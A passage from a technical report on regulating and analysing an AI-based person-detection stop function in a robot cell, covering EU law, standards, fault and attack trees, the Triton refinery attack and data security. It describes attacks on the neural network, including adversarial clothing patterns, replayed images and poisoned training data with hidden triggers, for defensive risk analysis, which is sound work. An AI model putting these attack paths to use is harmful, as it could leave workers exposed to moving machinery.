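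The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer qualifies, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. In the robot cell, the speed optimiser is not a safety component as long as a conventional device caps the speed, which is also the condition for usage level D. Without that device, it would be a safety component regardless of what its builder calls it.

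The Machinery Regulation uses the term "safety component" differently from the AI Act. In the Regulation, the term covers only components that a company places on the market independently, such as a scanner sold separately. A network that exists only inside one manufacturer's cell can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

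The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all products with digital elements that can connect to a device or network, from toys to industrial controllers. It applies whether or not the product contains AI or can injure anyone. Manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings, protect data and programs from unauthorised access, and minimise points of attack.

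Compared with the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act mainly adds duties after the sale. A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates during a support period, which normally lasts at least five years. It must list the product's software components so that it can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its machines. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours.

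A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity covers that part. The Omnibus copied this rule into Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find. However, Article 42 is not among the articles that apply to Section B products, so a machine builder should not rely on the rule unless the delegated act repeats it. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness.

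Standards for this law are also unfinished. Two basic drafts, one on vocabulary and one on principles and product risk management, are in a formal vote until 9 October 2026, according to a voting list from the Cypriot standards body CYS.

### The United States

Most American guidance on AI security is voluntary. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and, in December 2025, a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Neither document is binding on private manufacturers, but a customer can require compliance with either in a contract.

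The binding rules cover products and workplaces, not AI as such. Federal workplace law requires *employers* to guard dangerous machines, whatever technology the guard uses, and no outside body has to approve a robot's neural network before sale. The rules for medical devices are stricter. Since 2023, manufacturers of connected devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling cybersecurity vulnerabilities when they apply for approval. An American builder who sells a robot cell in Europe has to comply with the EU rules in full. When selling at home, the builder has more freedom but can cite compliance with fewer rules if a court has to decide after an accident whether the network was good enough.

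### The standards and their status

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general | Published; final vote on a new edition of part 1 closed in November 2026 | Safety |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | Published | Safety |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial automation and control systems | Published series | Security |
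| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | Published | Safety |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiency in road vehicles | Published | Safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 as a publicly available specification | Safety |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles | Published | Security |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published 2024; advice only | Safety |
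| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | AI and functional safety: requirements | In development | Safety, with general remarks on security |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 | The same: guidance | In development | As part 1 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | The same: examples | Committee draft; vote closed 11 April 2026 | As part 1 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | European draft for the AI Act | Security |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management for AI | European draft for the AI Act | Mainly safety, plus fundamental rights |
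| EN 50742 | Protection of machinery against corruption | Final draft, in final vote in October 2026 | Both: security for the sake of safety |

Machine builders are often more familiar with ISO 13849 than with IEC 61508. It grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a to e, and level d has the same range of dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2. The car industry has gone furthest in writing standards for AI itself. Part of ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers how to apply ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. A robot builder can borrow ideas from ISO/PAS 8800 but cannot claim conformity with it, because it is written for road vehicles.

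### What TS 22440 is meant to require

Unlike TR 5469, its successor will be a *technical specification*, which can contain requirements, so an assessor could check a system against it clause by clause. According to DIN's project entry, part 1 will set requirements on terms, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Engineers are supposed to use part 1 with the functional safety standard for their field, so it does not replace IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. Part 2 gives guidance on the same topics, and part 3 contains examples.

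Like TR 5469, the specification covers AI inside a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. Unless otherwise stated, it will apply to every type of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The main difference in substance is that the specification includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, according to the scope from ISO/IEC, while TR 5469 excluded malicious action. This is progress, but "general considerations" is cautious wording for a document that otherwise sets requirements, so the specification probably won't give builders a list of attacks to test or a pass mark.

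TS 22440 is still some way from publication. The committee vote on part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute, and a committee draft must pass at least one more vote before it can be published. The draft of IEC 61508-1 refers builders of class II software to TS 22440, so the new edition could be ready before the document it relies on.

### The gap between safety and security standards

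Safety levels and security levels cannot be converted into each other. A SIL or performance level describes how reliable a safety function is, while a security level in IEC 62443 describes the attacker that a system has to withstand, from somebody who causes trouble by accident to a well-funded specialist. A SIL 2 stop function without a network connection may need little protection against remote attackers, while a SIL 1 function with a permanent maintenance link may need a lot.

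EN 50742 is meant to connect the two for machinery. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes a three-step method. The manufacturer first identifies the software, data and interfaces that safety functions depend on. It then compares what likely attackers can do with the effort an attack would take. Finally, it weighs the possible injury against the likelihood of a successful attack and gives each safety function a *safety-related security level*, from 0 for completely isolated systems to 3 for those that face a serious threat. Manufacturers who already work with IEC 62443 can use that series instead. KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* explains that the standard was meant from the beginning to be compatible with existing security standards and to suit products as different as cordless screwdrivers and lifting platforms.

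The typical measures are access control, signed software, secure updates and checks that nobody has altered a message in transit within the machine. If the safety controller detects such an alteration, the machine must go to a safe state. These measures would stop someone from replacing the network's parameter file or feeding the network a recording of an empty floor.

They would not stop the printed jacket, which leaves every signature in the system valid. Yet wearing the jacket can be a foreseeable malicious attempt that leads to a hazardous situation, which section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand. According to CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the scope of the draft includes this requirement but excludes the safety of control systems as such. A builder could therefore follow EN 50742 and still have no defence against an adversarial pattern.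 Functional safety standards don't provide one either, because the tests they call for don't cover attackers who adapt. For now, the builder has to take attack methods from AI security research, run them against the safety function and justify the result without a harmonised standard. prEN 18282 may later fill part of this gap.

### When the European drafts will become usable

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment, and then through a formal vote on the revised text. CENELEC's *Finalization and implementation of European Standards* specifies that a text counts as ratified five weeks after CENELEC circulates a positive result. The standard is then published, but the Commission still has to assess it before listing its reference in the Official Journal.

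EN 50742 was in its final vote at the beginning of October 2026. If CENELEC circulates a positive result after 16 December, ratification will come after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, and the presumption of conformity will follow later. Manufacturers of the first machines under the new law may therefore have to prove protection against corruption without that presumption. For guidance, they can use the final draft and the Commission's chapter on protection against corruption, which the Machinery Expert Group approved on 5 November 2026 as a provisional part of the larger guide.

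In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed an *accelerated procedure* for the delayed AI Act standards. A draft that passes the enquiry can be published without a formal vote. Small groups of experts were also to finish the drafts that were furthest behind. The procedure saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text that may have changed considerably since the enquiry. The Commission still assesses the standard, but more for whether it fits the law than for whether its methods work. The time saved was not enough to keep the AI Act's original dates.

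### The robot cell on the EU market in 2027

Suppose the builder delivers the first cell in March 2027, and the network alone triggers the stop. The Machinery Regulation applies, but the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements and the new AI rules for machinery do not yet. The builder has to assess the risks, meet Annex III, compile technical documentation, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking.

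It is less clear whether an outside body must be involved. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation requires a *notified body*, an assessor authorised by a member state, for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". On the most natural reading, the cell's network is not self-evolving, because its parameters stay fixed in the factory.

The testing company Intertek reads the phrase more broadly. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that even a pre-trained model may fall under it if the model shows adaptive behaviour during operation, because the system's capability matters and not when it learns. Intertek (2025) acknowledges that the vast majority of deployed systems have fixed parameters, so the broad reading could cover a large share of all machine learning in safety functions, and "self-evolving" would then distinguish very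 little. Intertek also sells conformity assessments and benefits if more products need one. But the broad reading does fit the purpose of the list. The regulation reserves this strictest category for serious risks where, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or risk assessment methods are uncertain, and both are true of a network with fixed parameters.

The Commission's guide should settle the question in practice, but in October 2026 its editorial group had still not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. Until then, the outcome depends on two things:

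| | Network counts as self-evolving | Network does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a protective device | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards for such devices cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the cell only | Notified body, for the embedded system alone | Probably the builder's own assessment |

The upper right entry follows from a separate item in Annex I for "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". A builder who sells the camera and network as such a device will probably need a notified body under either reading, because there is no complete set of harmonised standards for neural networks in this role. The lower right entry is less certain. The item on self-evolving systems explicitly includes embedded ones, but the item on person detection does not, which suggests that neither item covers a built-in detector with fixed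 parameters.

It would be odd for the same network, equally able to miss a kneeling worker in either case, to need an outside assessment as a separate device but not when built into the cell. The classification could also affect which rules apply from 2028, since AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. The cautious course is to involve a notified body voluntarily, or at least to record the reasons for the classification. A builder can also avoid most of the problem by letting the laser scanner trigger the stop. The network then no longer ensures the safety function, and the scanner is a familiar type of device whose manufacturer has already dealt with its assessment.

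EU law applies to each unit when the manufacturer first supplies it, so the delivery date of every cell matters. A cell delivered on 10 December 2027 does not have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements, but an identical one delivered two days later does. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities also covers older units. Under the Omnibus, however, a manufacturer that sold one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's rules start can go on selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Omnibus contains no such exemption for the AI requirements that will be added to the Machinery Regulation. A builder who plans to sell the same cell beyond August 2028 should therefore collect evidence on accuracy, robustness and adversarial examples from the start, while the original training data and the people who labelled them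 are still available.

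## Analysing hazards and attacks together

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand both faults and foreseeable malicious attempts, so the builder of the robot cell has to find out what can go wrong by itself and what somebody could make go wrong. Safety engineers use a hazard analysis, starting from possible injuries and looking for their causes. Security engineers use a threat analysis, in which they identify what is worth attacking and trace each attack to the damage it does. Companies often give these jobs to different departments, and connecting the results is the hard part.

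### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

The engineers first describe the machine and the situations in which people use it, including cleaning and repair. They then ask how each function could misbehave. The stop function, for example, could fail to stop the robot, stop it too late, release it too early or stop it for no reason. A misbehaviour combined with a situation gives a hazardous event, such as "the robot keeps moving while a worker kneels beside the pallet". The engineers rate each event, and the ratings determine how reliable the safety function must be.

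*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ratings that ISO 26262 uses for cars. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (the situation is very improbable) to E4 (highly probable), and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three digits. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough.

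Machine builders who follow ISO 13849 ask similar questions about severity, frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. In the robot cell, an injury could be permanent, people enter often, and a worker who sees the arm coming has some chance of stepping back. These answers lead to performance level d, which matches the cell's SIL 2. If the worker had practically no chance of stepping back, the result would be level e, one grade higher. An attacker who controls the robot can change the answer about avoiding harm by making the robot start fast and without warning.

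The ratings depend on who assigns them, even though they look precise. *SAFARI* (2026), which tested language models on real industrial hazard analyses, reports that earlier attempts to structure such analyses still left the core ratings to expert judgement.

### Threat analysis and risk assessment

A threat analysis starts with *assets*, meaning anything whose loss or alteration could cause damage. In the robot cell, these include the camera images, the training data, the network's parameter file, the settings for the monitored floor area and the controller's program. For each asset, the analysts decide which property matters, usually its integrity or availability, and describe how an attacker could violate it. They then work out the *attack path*, the sequence of steps the attacker needs. For the printed jacket, an attacker would have to obtain the model or a similar one, compute a pattern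 that makes the model report an empty floor, print the pattern on a jacket and wear it into the cell.

The analysts rate the *feasibility* of each attack path by the time, skill, equipment and access it takes, and the *impact* by the damage it would do. Together, the two ratings determine the risk. The company then decides whether to reduce the risk, avoid it by dropping a feature, pass it on by contract or accept it.

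Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, analysed hazards and attacks side by side on a camera network for automated cars. They looked at five weaknesses, including poor robustness and poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes. One threat was a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rated this risk high, with high impact and medium feasibility, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They also rated the risk from poisoned training images high, with high feasibility because they considered the images easy to inject. They would accept a delay in passing on the network's output, as long as somebody monitors it.

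The authors acknowledge that all these ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or a second group of experts to check them. The poisoning rating also depends heavily on where the data comes from. Injecting poisoned images is easy if outsiders can contribute to the data, but much harder if the builder photographs its own factory floor and controls who can change the files.

### What each analysis misses

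A hazard analysis that considers only failures can miss hazards from a network that works as built but isn't good enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a car that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature may switch on in the wrong place. The conventional analysis rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. A second analysis under ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiency, found that the event could cause severe injuries and needed further investigation. Abbaspour and colleagues traced one possible cause to a problem in the network's training. They assumed that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit, so the example illustrates how a conventional analysis can miss such a hazard without establishing how often this happens.

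Hazard analysis also does not naturally cover the printed jacket, because nothing has failed and nobody has made a foreseeable mistake. Threat analysis covers the jacket but not the kneeling worker, because no attacker is involved. Yet both cases may come from the same weakness in the network, as Pavlitska and colleagues also point out.

Adding a few familiar techniques to an AI project does not close the gap. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that AI researchers have borrowed failure analysis, threat modelling and red teaming without practitioners' knowledge of these techniques' limits. The builder cannot learn from a general list of AI harms, for example, how a harm could arise in this cell or how probable it is.

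### The Triton attack

The best-known attack on a safety function involved no AI, but it shows what happens when people look for only one type of cause. In August 2017, attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). These controllers halt the process when they detect unsafe conditions, much as the stop function halts the robot. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the attackers had gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety system.

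The malware, now called Triton or Trisis, could replace the logic that decides when to shut the plant down. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) found that the malware did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products. A list of known software flaws would therefore not have revealed this attack path. An analyst might have found it by asking who could reach the programming workstation.

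The attack failed because a check of the program code did not pass and the controllers went to their safe state. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues describe the shutdown as inadvertent in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, and they later found the same attacker in a second facility. According to a press article circulated by InfoSec News, the safety system had already stopped the plant in June. People blamed a mechanical glitch, and the owners called in investigators only after the second outage in August. The attackers had about two more months because nobody treated the June stop as a possible attack.

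### A cause tree for the robot cell

A *fault tree* starts with the event that must not happen and works down to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. Here the top event is "person present, robot not stopped", and the network alone triggers the stop. Six events can lead to it, each with an accidental and a deliberate cause:

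| Event | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Usual check, and how an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image does not show the person | Dirt on the lens | Someone turns the camera away | A sharpness test finds dirt, but a picture of the wrong floor is sharp |
| The image is out of date | The video stream freezes | Someone replays a recording of an empty floor | A frame counter reveals a frozen stream, but an attacker can forge the count |
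| The network misjudges a good image | An unusual posture, such as kneeling | A crafted clothing pattern | More images of postures help with kneeling, but not necessarily with the pattern |
| The network has learned something wrong | Annotators mislabel kneeling workers | Someone poisons the training data | A second annotator finds wrong labels, but a poisoned image can have a correct one |
| The network's weights have changed | A memory fault flips some bits | Someone replaces the parameter file | A checksum reveals flipped bits, but an attacker can recalculate it |
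| The robot ignores a correct stop signal | A relay contact welds shut | Someone reprograms the safety controller | A regular stop test finds the relay, but a malicious program can behave well during tests |

The last column is the main reason to put faults and attacks in one tree. A frame counter protects against outdated images when a camera driver hangs and keeps sending the same picture, but not when an attacker replays a recording, which a safety engineer might overlook. To protect against replay, the builder needs a cryptographic signature that the attacker can't produce. The signature must cover the time as well as the picture, or an old recording would still pass.

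Some deliberate causes need several steps, which go under an AND gate. For a data poisoning attack to work, an attacker has to get poisoned images into the training set, the images have to pass the builder's checks, and somebody has to show the hidden trigger to the camera. Blocking any one of these steps prevents this attack.

The tree is useful even without probabilities, because it shows which single causes can produce the top event. In this version of the cell, each of the twelve causes is enough once a person is present. If the builder adds the laser scanner as a second way to trigger the stop, the causes in the first five rows are no longer enough on their own, because the scanner also has to miss the person. Any cause in the last row is still enough, because both signals go through the same controller to the same relay. A reprogrammed controller defeats both the camera and the scanner,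 so the builder should deal with that before spending more money on the network.

### Two analyses with exchange points

The most established way to combine the analyses is to keep them separate and specify what the teams must tell each other. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 for safety together with IEC 62443 for security. It distinguishes a *safety domain* from a *security domain*, each with its own people, activities and results. A higher-level risk assessment brings the two together, and a trade-off analysis addresses measures that conflict.

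The main link is the *security environment*, an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Safety engineers can analyse faults inside this area without considering every possible attack. Under the report's first guiding principle, countermeasures should protect safety systems and their functions from the effects of threats.

Engineers disagree about how far a safety analysis may assume that security countermeasures work. In *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, a mailing list discussion, one participant describes an attacker who takes over a device's software and makes trains collide. He asks how anyone could build a safe device without assuming that the countermeasures are effective. This is a fair question for attacks over a network, because a safety engineer cannot design a controller that stays safe whatever program an intruder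 loads onto it. But the assumption does not hold for the printed jacket, because nobody can declare countermeasures against adversarial patterns effective in the way that a locked cabinet or a signed update is. The safety analysis therefore has to list the jacket as an open cause.

For machinery, IEC TS 63074 (2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety controls. It also covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit through other parts of the machine. In the robot cell, for example, an attacker might reach the safety controller through the speed optimiser's internet connection.

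The car industry has a similar arrangement, with ISO 26262 for hazards and ISO/SAE 21434 for threats. Pavlitska and colleagues start both analyses from one description of the system and compare the resulting safety and security goals at the end. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, object that most integrated methods put the two analyses side by side without modelling how an attack and a fault influence each other. This criticism is partly justified, because exchange points work only if somebody asks the right question at the right moment, and the standards cannot guarantee that.

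### Joining attack trees to fault trees

An *attack tree* has the same gates as a fault tree, but its top event is the attacker's goal. Analysts can attach it to a fault tree wherever an attack would produce the same event as a fault. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, illustrate this with invented figures for a drone that crashes into a person. A rotor is damaged with a probability of 0.7, and the computer miscalculates with a probability of 0.2. An attacker can also flood the drone with messages, which requires finding the receiving component (0.1) and generating the traffic (0.8), so the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.08. If all the causes are independent, the attack raises the probability of a crash from 0.76 to about 0.78.

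Drawing such trees by hand for a real system takes a lot of work, so the SAFT-GT toolchain automates part of it. It reads the data flows in a running system, lists the installed software and searches public databases for known vulnerabilities. It then builds attack trees and attaches them to a fault tree in which a safety engineer has marked the events that an attack could cause. The attack trees describe individual software flaws and the fault tree describes broad events, so experts have to write the steps that connect them. A program then calculates the mean time until the top event, where a longer time is better.

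In a laboratory test with a quadcopter, the tool found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and produced a combined tree with up to 1,845 nodes. The run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database and listing software. This is fast enough to repeat the analysis after every software update, which would be impractical by hand.

The evidence that engineers would want to use the tool is weaker. Seven researchers attended a two-hour workshop, where they saw presentations but did not try the tool. Six of them rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant. Six were neutral about its overall applicability and one was positive, although they answered that question before hearing how the trees are combined. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that the study confirmed the tool's practical applicability.

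For the robot cell, the tool could help with the frozen video stream or the replaced parameter file if a known software flaw makes them possible. It would not find the attack with the printed jacket, which needs no software flaw. It also would not have found the route into the refinery from a list of product vulnerabilities. An expert can add such attacks by hand, but only if they have already thought of them.

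### Analysing control instead of failure

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks at a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. An accident can happen because a command was wrong for the situation, even if every component worked. STPA-Sec extends this to commands that an attacker has influenced. In the robot cell, its five steps would look like this:

1. Name the unacceptable losses, above all an injured worker.
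2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them, such as a moving robot with a person in reach.
3. List the control actions, including "stop", "release" and "change the monitored area".
4. Work out when each action would be unsafe. A stop is unsafe if it comes too late, and a release is unsafe while a second person is still inside.
5. Write constraints that prevent this, for instance that the controller may release the robot only after fresh images show an empty floor.

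The analysts then ask how a fault or an attacker could violate each constraint. The method works well for neural networks because it does not assume that a part has failed. It also covers people, such as the technician who changes the monitored area. Its weakness is that the analysts have to find the causes themselves in the fourth step, and for security they need to know hundreds of current vulnerabilities.

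Medical device makers particularly need such help. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. For more than 65 per cent of the devices that use machine learning, the summaries gave no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Some manufacturers may have done more than they published, but the group found that attackers could feed false data to 11 of the 15 devices it analysed in detail, often through another company's equipment.

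*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of the search. From a device's documents, the tool extracts the technologies that the device and its accessories use, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system. It looks up the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each technology and uses a language model to assess which of them would let an attacker change the data. The language model then describes a possible attack in five stages, from gathering information to the effect on the patient. The researchers tested the tool on five approved products, including an app that recommends insulin doses and software that detects eye disease in diabetics.

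The tool found all 30 technologies that the documents named. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57, of which the authors confirmed 36 (63 per cent). They also checked 22 of the 108 it had rejected and found none that mattered, but the sample was small enough that the tool could still have missed about a dozen.

The paper also reports 95.3 per cent accuracy for the attack descriptions, but this is the average of five device scores, four of which are 100 per cent. Counted by description, 32 of 36 were correct, or 89 per cent. Two other language models judged the descriptions, and they may share the first model's errors. The time saved is less doubtful. The paper estimates that an analyst would need five and a half hours for the eye disease software, while the tool took about three minutes. The tool can produce a first draft for a person to check, as the paper recommends.

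Two of the tool's design choices would matter in a factory. Its limit of ten recent entries can leave out older flaws in equipment that has been running for years. Mitra and colleagues mention, for example, that the camera for the eye disease software comes with a Windows 7 computer. The tool also discards vulnerabilities that only interrupt a service. In the robot cell, repeated interruptions can lead staff to disable the stop function, so an analyst there would have to add these vulnerabilities back.

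### Attack likelihood as a number

Relays have failure rates because thousands of similar relays fail without anyone intending it, whereas attackers choose their target, method and moment. If the video stream in the robot cell freezes for one minute at a random time, and workers enter 10 times an hour, the chance that somebody enters during that minute is about 15 per cent. An attacker who can see the door will start the recording when a worker walks in, which raises the chance to close to 100 per cent. Similarly, the attackers in the refinery could have disabled the safety system first and then made the plant malfunction, as the article from InfoSec News points out.

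An attack can also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas random failures are scattered over time. If a manufacturer has 1,000 identical cells, hardware faults will occur in different cells on different days, but a clothing pattern that defeats the network in one cell will probably work in all the others on the same day.

Numbers still have some use. Pekaric and colleagues take theirs from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a known vulnerability. They turn the score *p* into a rate:

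λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / 30 days

A score of 10 per cent thus corresponds to one successful attack in about 285 days. The formula treats worldwide exploitation as an attack on one particular drone, and it assumes a constant rate, although attackers' interest varies. The published example also mixes units, since attack rates are per second but the rotor's probability of 0.7 is used unchanged as a rate. Read literally, this rate means that the rotor would break after about 1.4 seconds on average, and no attack could make much difference. The authors advise against reading the result as an absolute prediction and use it only to compare versions of the same system, which is sensible provided the units are right.

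Li and colleagues go further and calculate the probability that a connected car suffers both a hardware failure and a successful attack. They use a *copula*, a function that joins two separate probability distributions and has a parameter for how strongly they depend on each other:

P(both by time *t*) = C(F₁(*t*), F₂(*t*))

Here F₁ is the probability of a hardware failure by time *t*, F₂ is the probability of a successful attack, and C is the copula. Attack attempts become more frequent until the manufacturer releases a patch, and then decline. In one simulation over 200 hours, the probability of a hardware failure was 0.18 per cent and the probability of a successful attack was 44 per cent. The probability of both was 0.08 per cent if the two events were independent, but 0.18 per cent with a correlation of 0.65. In another simulation, releasing the patch after 48 hours instead of 24 roughly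 doubled the joint probability.

The mathematics illustrates why multiplying two probabilities can be too optimistic, but the inputs are mostly assumptions. The paper found no data set that records attacks and faults in the same component, so its correlation is an assumed value. Its attack rate is based on a hacking competition in which 48 teams attacked driver assistance systems, with an assumed initial success rate of three in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, the teams' more than 160,000 attempts should have produced about five successes, but none succeeded. The benefit of early patching is also assumed, because attacks in the model decline as soon as the patch is out.

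A builder must also check whether harm requires both a fault and an attack or only one of them. The chance of both matters when two protections have to fail before anyone is hurt. If the network alone stops the robot, either event is enough, so the chance of at least one matters. A stronger positive correlation lowers that chance, because the two events coincide more often.

For the robot cell, it makes more sense to ask what happens if somebody attacks than how likely an attack is. A tester can wear 50 different patterned jackets and count how often the robot keeps moving, but cannot measure how many people will want to try this next year. The builder can use broad feasibility ratings to decide which attacks to address first, while leaving those ratings out of the SIL 2 calculation, whose limits concern random hardware failures.

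### One analysis or two

The main reason for a single analysis is that separate safety and security teams would each consider some causes incompletely. In the cause tree, a frozen video stream and a replayed recording produce the same event. Separate teams might choose a frame counter for the first and a signature for the second, without noticing that one well-designed signature could detect both. A single analysis also avoids having two descriptions of the machine that diverge over time.

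A combined analysis is difficult because few people know both safety and security well. Even in the workshop on SAFT-GT, the participants had more experience with safety than with security. Pekaric and colleagues also observe that specialists find it much easier to draw separate fault and attack trees than a combined one. The two analyses also go out of date at different rates. The ways a robot arm can crush somebody hardly change in ten years, while a new software flaw can make a threat analysis out of date overnight. If both analyses are in one document, each new flaw reopens the safety analysis, and a quick patch may then have to wait for a new approval. A shared document also creates a secrecy problem, because an operator needs to know the hazards but should not receive details of how to attack the system.

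For most builders, two analyses with a shared cause tree are therefore the better choice. The safety team supplies the hazardous events, and the security team treats them as the damage that attacks could cause. The security team then gives the safety team a list of assumptions, for example that nobody can load a parameter file without a valid signature. Whenever one of these assumptions fails, the safety team has to review the tree. A very small company where the same two engineers do everything has less reason to separate the work.

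### When safety and security goals conflict

*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) distinguishes four relationships between safety and security measures: one can depend on the other, or they can reinforce each other, conflict, or be independent. The code check in the refinery is an example of reinforcement because it brought the plant to a safe state and exposed the intruders. Conflicts are harder to find because each measure looks sensible to the team that proposed it.

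A robot's stop function can create a hazard. Suppose somebody discovers that holding a photograph of a person in front of the camera stops the robot, and does so three times an hour. If each restart takes five minutes, the cell loses a quarter of its production time. The hazard analysis rates a stop without cause as harmless, and the threat analysis records only lost production. After a week, the shift supervisor bridges the stop contact to meet the delivery date, and the robot no longer stops for the next worker who enters the cell. According to the IEC's guidance on machinery security, an attack on a machine's availability can lead someone to bypass a safety function.

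Common tree methods handle conflicts between safety and security badly. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains that modelling a conflict requires some form of negation, because what helps one goal harms the other. Standard fault trees and attack trees have only gates that combine causes, and several combined versions allow attacks to lead to faults but not the reverse. STPA-Sec is more likely to reveal a conflict, because analysts using it ask when a stop command would be unsafe and treat the supervisor as part of the system.

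The builder can make the bypass less tempting and less dangerous. A key switch could let staff continue at a speed low enough for a worker to step away, and the controller could record every unexplained stop. If several occur in one shift, staff should call the security team as well as maintenance. Making the network less sensitive would also reduce the false stops, but the network would then miss more people, so this is a poor response to an attack.

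Other conflicts are easier to settle. Passwords protect the controller's settings, but nobody should have to log in before pressing an emergency stop. The builder can therefore let anyone stop the robot and require authorisation only to restart it. Checking the signatures on the camera images also takes time. If the check delays the stop by 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second gets 16 centimetres closer to the robot, so the builder has to extend the protected area by that distance.

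## Securing the data and the model

In the robot cell, a poisoned image, a wrong label or a swapped parameter file can cause the robot to keep moving next to a person. Protecting only the program code doesn't prevent these faults, because none of them involves a coding mistake. Functional safety for a trained network therefore includes protecting the data.

### Data as part of the specification

Engineers who write conventional safety software keep the specification under change control so that nobody can delete a requirement unnoticed. Training data need the same control because they partly specify what the system should do. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners who develop machine learning for critical uses in cars and telecommunications. They found major uncertainty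 about how to specify training data, and therefore about how to specify the system's final function. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, add that training data contain assumptions nobody has written down. For example, if every worker in the cell's images wears dark overalls, the network may depend on that, although no document mentions it.

The integrity of the training data is a safety requirement. Someone who deletes all images of kneeling workers also removes the requirement to detect them, and without change control nobody will notice until the network misses one. Confidentiality and privacy are separate aims that need their own measures. Encryption, for example, stops outsiders from viewing the images, but it does not show whether a colleague with the key has changed the labels.

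The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance lists ten general practices, from tracking where data come from to deleting them securely, and then discusses the data supply chain, poisoned data and gradual changes in the input. It sets no thresholds, so an assessor can use it as a checklist but not to decide whether a system passes.

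### From the first image to the log

The table follows the data through the robot cell:

| Stage | Accidental fault | Attack | Possible consequence | Protection | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
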